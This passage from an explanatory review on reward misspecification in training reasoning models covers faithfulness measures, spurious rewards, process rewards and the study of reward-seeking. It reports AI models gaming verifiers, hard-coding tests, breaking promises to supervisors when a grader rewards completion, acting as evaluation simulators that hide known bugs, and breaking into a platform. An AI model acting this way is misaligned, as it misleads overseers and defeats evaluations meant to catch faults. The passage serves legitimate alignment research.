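A model may also be confident early without using a shortcut, simply because the question is easy. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by using hard maths questions. But they chose the cut-off for flagging an answer using examples they had already labelled, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have.

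The written reasoning also misled reward models, which are trained to score responses. Zhang and colleagues tested two leading ones on a mixture of shortcut and honest answers. Among the maths answers these models accepted, the share that were correct was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share free of shortcuts. The reward models accepted fewer shortcuts when the answers flagged by the confidence method carried a warning. Without such a warning, training on their scores could reinforce the shortcut.

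### Two measures of written reasoning

A model's answer may also not depend on its written reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how outcome rewards change the role of this reasoning.

Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), shows how much the answer depends on the text before it. Suppose the reasoning has T tokens. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer if it has to answer after the first k tokens, and let p_T be the probability after all of them. Then

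CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and r of the same event,

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2,

where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for a certain event against an impossible one.

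For example, suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408, and that each step is one token. If the probability of answering 408 is 0.1 after the first step, 0.5 after the second and 1 after the third, the divergences are 0.76, 0.31 and 0, and CIR is their average, 0.36. If a model has already chosen 408 because of its length, it may write the same three steps, but with the probability of answering 408 at 1 after every step, which gives a CIR of 0.

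The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), shows whether the text alone yields the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, the verifier, once with the question and once without. With t′ as the edited reasoning, q as the question and ŷ as the verifier's answer,

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

The verifier can get 408 from "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, now add them" without being given the question, so SR is 1. SR is 0 for "multiply the two numbers carefully", because the verifier needs the question to know which numbers to multiply.

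Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) differs from reward sufficiency, which does not depend on what the model writes. A model can earn full reward by choosing the longer answer even when its accompanying text has an SR of 0.

Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. If the text gives the two products wrongly as 350 and 58, the verifier still gets 408 and SR is still 1. A low CIR does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because the model may have multiplied correctly inside its network before writing anything.

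### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check. The reward depended only on the final answer. During training, causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answers.

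In a task that required several changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a general plan that never showed the intermediate grids. On one kind of logic puzzle, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here" before its answers, a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

Causal importance and sufficiency rose together reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. When the improvement was smaller, sufficiency fell in 63% of tasks. But both rose on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, so 50 points is not a fixed boundary.

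Yu and colleagues trained another set of models to answer directly, to test whether the models needed the reasoning. In tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct-answer models did about as well as those trained to reason, and were on average 5 points more accurate. In tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate.

So the reasoning text mostly stopped contributing to the answers where the model could learn the task without it. An outcome reward does not favour informative reasoning in such a task. These measures can't show whether the direct answers came from a sound method. A better test would be to change a feature of the puzzles that should not matter, as Yang and colleagues did with their cues.

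The model's starting point made a large difference. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, in solutions written by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. After the model trained on 64 of these solutions and then received the usual outcome rewards, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. The same outcome reward can therefore strengthen useful reasoning if the model already produces it. Yu and colleagues also raised both measures by adding them to the reward.

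### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on correct answers favours sound reasoning because sound reasoning reaches correct answers more often. For a given question, let α be the probability that a response with sound reasoning has the right answer, and β the probability for a response with flawed reasoning. The argument needs the condition

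α > β,

which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence.

They consider training that compares each response with others to the same question, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. If a share p of the responses contain sound reasoning, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. A sound response earns α on average, which exceeds the group's average by (1 − p)(α − β). Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, gives the average training scores in a large group:

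sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the scores are about +0.84 and −0.36. Training makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning itself.

This works as long as flawed reasoning does not reliably reach the correct answer. If flawed reasoning amounts to guessing, its chance β of picking the right option is 0.5 with two options and 0.1 with ten. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats β as a mixture of guessing and systematic preference. Adding options reduces the part due to guessing, but does not necessarily weaken a systematic preference, such as one for longer answers.

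With the thousand arithmetic questions, a shortcut can reverse the result. Suppose half the responses calculate, with a 3% error rate, and the rest choose the longer answer. On the 980 ordinary questions, α is 0.97 and β is 1, so the condition fails. Calculating gets an average score of −0.12 on these questions and +0.97 on the 20 awkward ones. Its totals are about −121 and +19, so training favours choosing the longer answer overall.

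Dividing by σ makes this imbalance worse. Nearly every response to an ordinary question is correct, so σ is small and each calculation error counts heavily. Without that division, the totals would be −14.7 and +9.7. If the longer answer is always right and the calculation never contains an error, α and β are both 1, so every response earns the same reward and training does not favour any response over another.

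Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, offer another way to see this condition. They point out that if designers want valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. On that view β is the false-positive rate and 1 − α is the false-negative rate. The survey describes a theory in which the speed of learning is proportional to

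J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate),

and here J equals α − β. If J is negative, training moves in the wrong direction.

Gupta and Joshi also find that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Models can tolerate many random errors, but they can learn to produce the responses that a checker wrongly accepts. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as lucky answers become less common, but it would rise if the model got better at using a reliable shortcut. They acknowledge that a misleading correlation can break their condition and reinforce flawed reasoning.

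### How often the reasoning was sound

Earlier researchers had found that a base model, given enough attempts at a problem, could often match a version trained with RLVR. This suggested that RLVR only increased how often a model produced solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues objected that some of the base model's correct answers followed bad reasoning, so they counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was correct and another language model rated the reasoning as correct. The second model checked each response several times, and the researchers reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand.

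One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained version did better at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are stronger evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics questions.

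In a training run of their own, Wen and colleagues also found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward. But after 180 steps, when the model got nearly every easy training question right, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy improved faster than the soundness of the reasoning.

These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Wen and colleagues' judge checked whether the written reasoning was valid, while causal importance measures whether it affected the answer. A model that picks 408 for its length and then writes out a correct multiplication would satisfy the judge and have a CIR of 0. The tasks also differed. Competition problems usually take many steps, and Yu and colleagues found that both of their measures rose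 on hard maths problems too.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that accuracy could rise substantially even when the reward was unrelated to correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
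|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer that the starting model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a random half of responses | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse. The effect was also much weaker on the 2025 AIME problems, where correct rewards had a clear advantage and the others changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

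Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses containing code from 65% to over 90%.

A random reward does not favour code, so something else in the training must have favoured it. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of a response. They argue that this limit affects likely and unlikely behaviour unequally, so it can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

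Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. On newly generated calculations, the Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random and wrong rewards gave unstable or marginal gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the known leaks concern test sets such as MATH-500, and that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's responses are.

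Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a simpler objection to several papers of this kind. They argue that if training has supposedly improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, which needs no further training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes gave it a high score before training.

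Leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. One of its experiments trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same responses with the same random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after some training on more specialised text. When the earlier version had written the responses, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to as much as 80%, while the earlier version never finished above 9.5%. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6, so the 80% run was exceptional.

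The prompt also affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one version's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The researchers conclude that random updates sometimes reinforce useful behaviour that the model can already produce in response to the prompt.

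Whatever causes these gains, if a random reward can produce most of an improvement, a similar improvement under correct rewards does not show that those rewards taught the model to reason. The evidence also counts against blaming outcome rewards for every shortcut a trained model uses, because training may only have made a shortcut the model already used more common.

### Stronger models

The models in these training experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of 2026. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle described several trains, stated which were eastbound, and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The automatic checker tested only whether the rule labelled those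 trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

To detect lists of names, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept attributes such as colour the same. A real rule still works in this counterfactual test, but a list of names fails. Models of the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, sometimes gave lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers class as not trained with RLVR, never did. Some of the lists looked like rules, for example by saying that a train was eastbound if it contained any of several named cars.

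Harder puzzles and longer reasoning made this more common. Together, the models gave 40 lists in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing them does not by itself show the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model with different checkers. With the original checker, a growing gap opened between the reward and the score after renaming. With a checker that renamed the trains and cars first, the gap stayed near zero.

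This is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the original checker accepted answers that the designers did not want. It still shows that a capable model can learn to earn its reward without doing the intended reasoning, and that more time to reason may not help. The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.

A reward for the final answer alone does not penalise a needless search, and this weakness does not depend on the model's size. But the 80% threshold for the planted cue and the 50-point improvement in accuracy come from small models and short training runs, so there is little reason to expect the same figures elsewhere.

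It is also hard to predict whether written reasoning matters more or less in more capable models. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores in most tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B more often ended with reasoning from which the verifier could recover the answer. But a stronger model can solve more problems without writing anything down, and any reasoning it writes for those problems may have no effect on the answer.

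Outside researchers can't easily settle this for commercial models, because measuring causal importance requires interrupting the reasoning and reading the probability of each answer. Helff and colleagues could not see GPT-5's reasoning, so their test used only its final outputs.

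## When the learned goal is the evaluator's approval

In CoinRun, moving right worked as a proxy goal only because of where the coin was, but producing whatever the evaluator will score highly is a proxy goal available in every task with a reward. The evaluator may be a person, a test program or another model. An agent that pursues the evaluator's approval behaves in the same way as one that pursues the intended goal, except where the evaluator makes a mistake.

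The evaluator's approval is an unusually hard proxy to train away. Langosco and colleagues could correct the CoinRun agent by adding cases in which running right did not lead to the coin. But an agent that seeks approval and correctly predicts the evaluator's verdict earns full reward everywhere, including where the verdict is wrong. In those situations, an agent that pursues the intended goal loses reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a wider range of training situations may not remove the goal of winning approval. The agent can still lose reward when it mispredicts the evaluator, but further training would mostly improve its predictions.

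### Judging whether code is correct

Friedl and colleagues analyse this proxy as part of a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. In their example, an agent reads pieces of code and states whether each one is correct, and a human engineer supplies the training labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to report either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct, because both policies earn full reward. If the agent later meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, it will report the bugs it detects under the first policy, but under the second it will call the code correct even if it has detected them.

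An agent with the second policy is an evaluation simulator, because it gives the evaluator's best guess as its own answer. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable. That answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on a linesman who is nearly always right but is wrong this time. However, Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. This is a reason to train honesty by rewarding true answers, but their Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 describe two ways this can fail.

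### Mistakes that the agent can predict

Let Y be the truth about a piece of code, E the engineer's verdict and D the agent's answer. The developers can't see Y directly, so the reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given everything the agent observes,

most probable value of E ≠ most probable value of Y.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. The reward depends only on matching the evaluator's verdict, so the optimal answer is the verdict the evaluator is most likely to give. When a capable agent's best guess at the truth is different, giving the optimal answer means saying something it does not believe.

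Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain timing bug in 80% of the code that contains it, while the agent always detects it. For code with this bug, answering "incorrect" earns 0.2 on average and answering "correct" earns 0.8. If the engineer instead finds every bug but presses the wrong button at random 10% of the time, the true answer earns 0.9 on average and the false one 0.1, so the agent still earns more by answering truthfully. Gupta and Joshi's survey of automatic checkers found a similar difference between random errors and errors that a model can learn to exploit.

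The guarantee covers only agents that are exactly optimal. If the timing bug occurs in 1% of the training code, approving it raises the average reward by just 0.006, so a learner that stops slightly short of the optimum could still report the bug. The theorem also depends on conditions from Richens and Everitt's work on causal models, including that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. A system that only judges code fits this condition better than one that also rewrites it.

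### When every training label is right

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who is always right in training but wrong in at least one situation outside it. If the training method is indifferent between the agents that are optimal in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a utility function that rewards the true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator (D = E). The two have the same optimal policies in training but different ones where the evaluator errs, so the earlier lemma about ambiguous training environments applies. Developers who want an honest agent need it to give true answers even where the evaluator is wrong, although training rewarded it only for agreeing with an evaluator who was right.

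Like the lemma, the theorem shows only what can happen, and it depends on the assumption of indifference. Requiring better performance doesn't remove that indifference. For example, Friedl and colleagues describe a method that keeps training until the agent passes a capability threshold. The threshold excludes weak agents, but the honest agent and the simulator both pass it.

To choose between them, the developers need something other than scores for answers. They could read the agent's beliefs from its internal workings and reward answers that match them, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. Or they could have good reason to expect training to favour honesty, perhaps because honesty is easier to learn. A simulator might be the more complicated policy because it has to model the engineer as well as the code. But a language model has already learned a great deal from human writing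 about what people tend to believe, so honesty may have little advantage.

Developers can also improve the evaluator, since better tools would let an engineer check claims that could not be checked before. Astronomers similarly inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before they observed it directly with a telescope. Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will become observable, though, and their theorem applies even if the evaluator errs in only one situation.

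Researchers have deliberately given a language model roughly this goal by training it to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew that users would not want it. The model then exploited five reward-model errors that the researchers had left out of its training, as well as new ones they introduced during testing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a replication for testing methods of finding hidden goals. These models show that the goal can extend beyond the errors used in training, but they do not show how often ordinary training would produce it.

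### A bad habit from honest answers

Correct labels can also fail when the test problems are of the same kind as the training problems. In 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test. A program can pass it only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

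The researchers collected their training data from the model itself. In a standing instruction in the prompt, they told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and that otherwise it would earn no reward. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and used another language model to filter out remaining hacks. They also read many answers themselves and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed. This left 146 answers, each with the model's reasoning followed by an honest program.

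The researchers then trained the model to imitate these answers. The model hacked less often afterwards when they kept the instruction encouraging hacking in the prompt, but significantly more often than before training when they deleted it. In the second case, it hacked nearly as often as after ordinary training on only hacks. One commenter objected to that comparison because the ordinary training had kept the instruction and may have taught the model to obey it rather than to hack unprompted.

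The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest programs. Half of the reasoning traces included a mention of the test cases, 32% a stated intention to pass them, and 20% an observation that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the faulty tests but then wrote the correct program. Training a model to imitate such answers strengthens its attention to the tests as well as its tendency to write honest programs.

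Several commenters thought the experiment's weak point was that the labels were perfect only for the final programs, so the retained reasoning could have passed on the habit. They suggested training on the programs alone, and some expected this to remove most of the effect. The researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test. If the commenters are right, the result is less surprising, but it still matters for training with outcome rewards, where these answers would receive full reward.

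Training on the same 146 answers also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so the effect is unlikely to depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could learn from its own text.

The experiment covered one kind of programming task and used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game their tests. The experiment also isn't a standard case of goal misgeneralisation, because the training data included every type of problem that appeared in the test.

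### When training rewards the exploit

A simpler explanation for such gaming is that training rewarded it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on models that learn to exploit scoring flaws. According to Højmark and colleagues, who discuss this work alongside similar studies, training on overt exploits increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the models learned to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

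Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. The training prompt tells the model that the exploit is acceptable, so using it becomes a way of following instructions. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner did roughly the reverse when they deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

The Anthropic case begins as specification gaming, because the reward was flawed. As in Theorem 5.1, the evaluator made mistakes in training and the models learned them. The Anthropic result does not show what happens when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, which is the case Theorem 5.2 covers. The behaviour resembles goal misgeneralisation later, when it spreads to tasks where the original exploit is of no use.

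### Whether training produces agents that pursue reward

Neither theorem establishes which goal training would favour. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that primarily value reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

The argument concerns algorithms such as PPO, which trained most of the game-playing agents and use reward to strengthen the computations that led to it. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. While it does this, its network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers the reward directly, its training has given it no particular tendency to press the button.

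Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If reaching a goal is the only way to earn reward, and the goal is the only red object, training favours "reach the goal", "reach red objects" and "get reward" to the same degree. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not generally try to maximise theirs.

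In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, objected that this requires the reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the human would rate highest.

Suppose a grader departs from the designers' wishes in a predictable way on 20 of 1,000 tasks. An agent that always does what the designers want earns an average reward of 0.98, while one that always does what it predicts the grader will approve earns 1.00. The wrong goal therefore earns more, by the same margin by which flawless calculation beat choosing by length in the original set of arithmetic questions.

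Training may not produce the goal that earns the most reward. Steve Byrnes pointed out that an agent may come to value completing the task from early examples in which doing so also earns reward. Regularisation, which penalises some policies more than others, could then preserve that goal even if another would earn slightly more.

Turner has since withdrawn part of this argument. He originally assumed that an agent would learn to care about its task before it had any concept of reward. But a language model has read about rewards and graders in pretraining, so it can already produce thoughts about them, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

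On this view, a model that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to do its task, which is different from pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model gradually towards altering its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence about tampering, but a model could pursue a grader's approval without altering the reward function.

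### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a broader criterion than Turner's. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This includes models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification.

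Researchers test whether a model is seeking its grader's approval by changing what it believes the grader wants. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents, then give both the same task. In one experiment, the first set describes a grader that rewards completing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The second set reverses these preferences. The researchers use training rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test and respond to what it thinks the testers want.

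In this task, the model must either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, one saved early and one saved late in a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
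|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two columns together show that the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward. Developers who tested it only under a grader known to reward honesty would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made the model more honest.

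As a side effect, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version to well below its original rate, perhaps because every document discussed honesty at length. The comparison also covers only two points in one training run.

A broader test used harmless preferences, such as which style of loop to write. On average across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training went on, although the trend varied in strength between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities, neither of them a grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that it had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

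Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit scoring flaws. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This fits the idea that learning particular exploits can make a model more sensitive to graders in general.

The two versions of o3 openly discussed their graders in about 30% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. In one example that the researchers picked out, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that a grader would reward an even one, and the late version gave an even number. That comes close to Turner's criterion of choosing reward over the task. Models' statements about grading are hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a model that reasoned about maximising "reward", "grade"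 and "score" but used the words somewhat interchangeably, so it may have had only a general tendency to try to do well.

### How far the evidence goes

The o3 versions were unfinished models, so these figures do not show how common reward-seeking is in models that people use. Meinke (2026), one of the researchers behind the o3 study, goes further in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describing models as now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, more cautiously describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like the pursuit of good results in training and evaluations. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward on the current task is only one of several similar goals a model might have.

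Meinke also distinguishes reward-seeking from exploiting flaws. A model may consider hard-coding the answers to some tests, expect a grader to notice, and therefore write the program properly. A penalty for hard-coding would not affect this model, because it already behaves as the designers wanted. Its reward-seeking would show in its behaviour only when it expected no grader, or one it could fool.

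As an example of the danger, Meinke cites an incident in which AI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded the break-in itself, and that the models did it because they were pursuing high reward. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes something about training that outsiders cannot check.

Christiano returned to the subject in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. Part of the concern, Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training gives systems an incentive to score highly instead of to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The forecast also depends on how fast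 AI advances and whether developers slow down, so it is not separate evidence that models pursue scores.

Christiano also said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A model that does this can pass a safety evaluation whether or not it has the intended goal.

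Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano later that month, and summarises him in *Paul Christiano* as saying that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A better grader makes fewer mistakes, so an agent that pursues its approval will do what the designers want in more situations. But the agent's goal is still approval, and the grader's remaining mistakes are likely to be in the cases that are hardest to check.

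## Rewarding the steps instead of the outcome

If only the final answer is graded, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct calculation. One way to improve this is to add a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. A shortcut may then not be enough to earn a high reward, because a policy that only guesses the answer will usually fail the checks on its steps. But passing those checks does not prove that the policy used the steps to reach its answer, and the checker can make mistakes.

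### How step scores change the ranking

Suppose a checker looks at three parts of a response to "What is 17 × 24?": the product 17 × 20, the product 17 × 4 and the chosen answer. Each correct part earns a third of a point. In the original set of 1,000 questions, the learner that picks the longer answer still chooses correctly 98% of the time. If it makes up the two products and gets each right 10% of the time, its average reward is

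(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.39.

The learner that calculates slips on 3% of questions. If each slip spoils one of the products as well as the answer, it earns

(0.985 + 0.985 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.98.

Outcome reward alone put the guesser slightly ahead, by 0.98 to 0.97.

For free-form reasoning, the checker is usually another model, called a process reward model, which gives each step a probability of being correct. Multiplying the probabilities is one way to score the whole solution. Three steps at 0.9 give 0.73, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the product is 0.08. The average would still be 0.63.

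The checker learns from labelled steps. People can label them by hand, which is expensive. A cheaper method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step, and labels the step by how often the model reaches the correct answer. This brings back the original problem, because the label again depends on the outcome. In the arithmetic set, completions from the step "the longer answer is usually right" would be correct 98% of the time, so that step would get a higher label than one that starts an actual calculation.

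### From choosing solutions to training on them

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school maths problems. Both led to similar accuracy on final answers, and outcome feedback needed less labelling. But getting sound steps required either process feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. At best, the researchers reduced the share of wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

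For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained a checker on these labels and used it to pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a checker trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. They did not use the checker's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

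Reaching that kind of accuracy no longer requires a step checker. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with outcome rewards, and it reached 79.2% on a similar set of problems. Automatic checks on final answers became the standard reward instead of step scores. DeepSeek avoided step-scoring models partly because they proved exploitable in long training runs.

That experience suggests a limit of the 2023 result, in which the checker picked among finished solutions and so faced only the errors a fixed model happened to make. When the checker supplies the training reward, training shifts the model towards whatever the checker accepts.

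### Guessing first and deriving afterwards

Chen and colleagues argue that process rewards exclude shortcuts altogether, which would make them more than a source of frequent feedback. Let Z_t be the t-th step and let R_t be 1 if the checker accepts it. The proof of their Theorem 3 uses the objective

J = Σ E[log P(R_t = 1 | Z_t)],

which reaches its maximum of 0 when every step is certain to pass. If a shortcut cannot produce valid steps, the probabilities are low and J is far below 0. In the arithmetic example, with logarithms to base 2, made-up products with a 10% chance of passing bring J down to about −6.7, while the calculating learner's J is about −0.09. So no optimal policy relies on the shortcut.

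The argument makes sense only for J, but the objective in the theorem is the sum of I(Z_t; R_t), which measures how much each step reveals about the checker's verdict. That can't be what a designer wants to maximise. The sum is 0 for a learner whose steps always pass, because the verdict is known in advance, while a learner that gets half its steps wrong in ways the checker can detect scores a full bit per step.

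Even then, the conclusion is close to the premise, because a policy that fails the step checks earns less than one that passes them. The substantive claim is the assumption that a shortcut leads straight from the question to the answer and contains no information about the steps between. This assumption fits the paper's experiment with altered arithmetic rules, where a model that went back to the usual order of operations made its mistake at a definite step that a checker could catch.

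Rewarding the steps doesn't work well for a model that guesses the answer and then works backwards. Asked for 17 × 24, such a model picks 408 because it is the longer answer, writes that 17 × 20 is 340, and subtracts 340 from 408 to fill in 68 for 17 × 4. Every line is true, so the checker accepts them all. If the longer answer had been 398, the same method would have given 58 for 17 × 4, and the checker would have rejected it. The checker therefore penalises working backwards only when the guess is wrong, and the outcome reward already penalised those cases. If the longer answer is always correct, this policy earns the full process reward.

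A more capable model could choose its answer by length and then write a genuine derivation. On the 20 awkward questions, it would write two correct products but still choose 398. With a third of a point for each part, its average reward is only 0.0067 below that of flawless calculation. The gap was 0.02 under the outcome reward, so sharing the reward among the steps has reduced the penalty for relying on length. Multiplying the three scores would restore the gap of 0.02.

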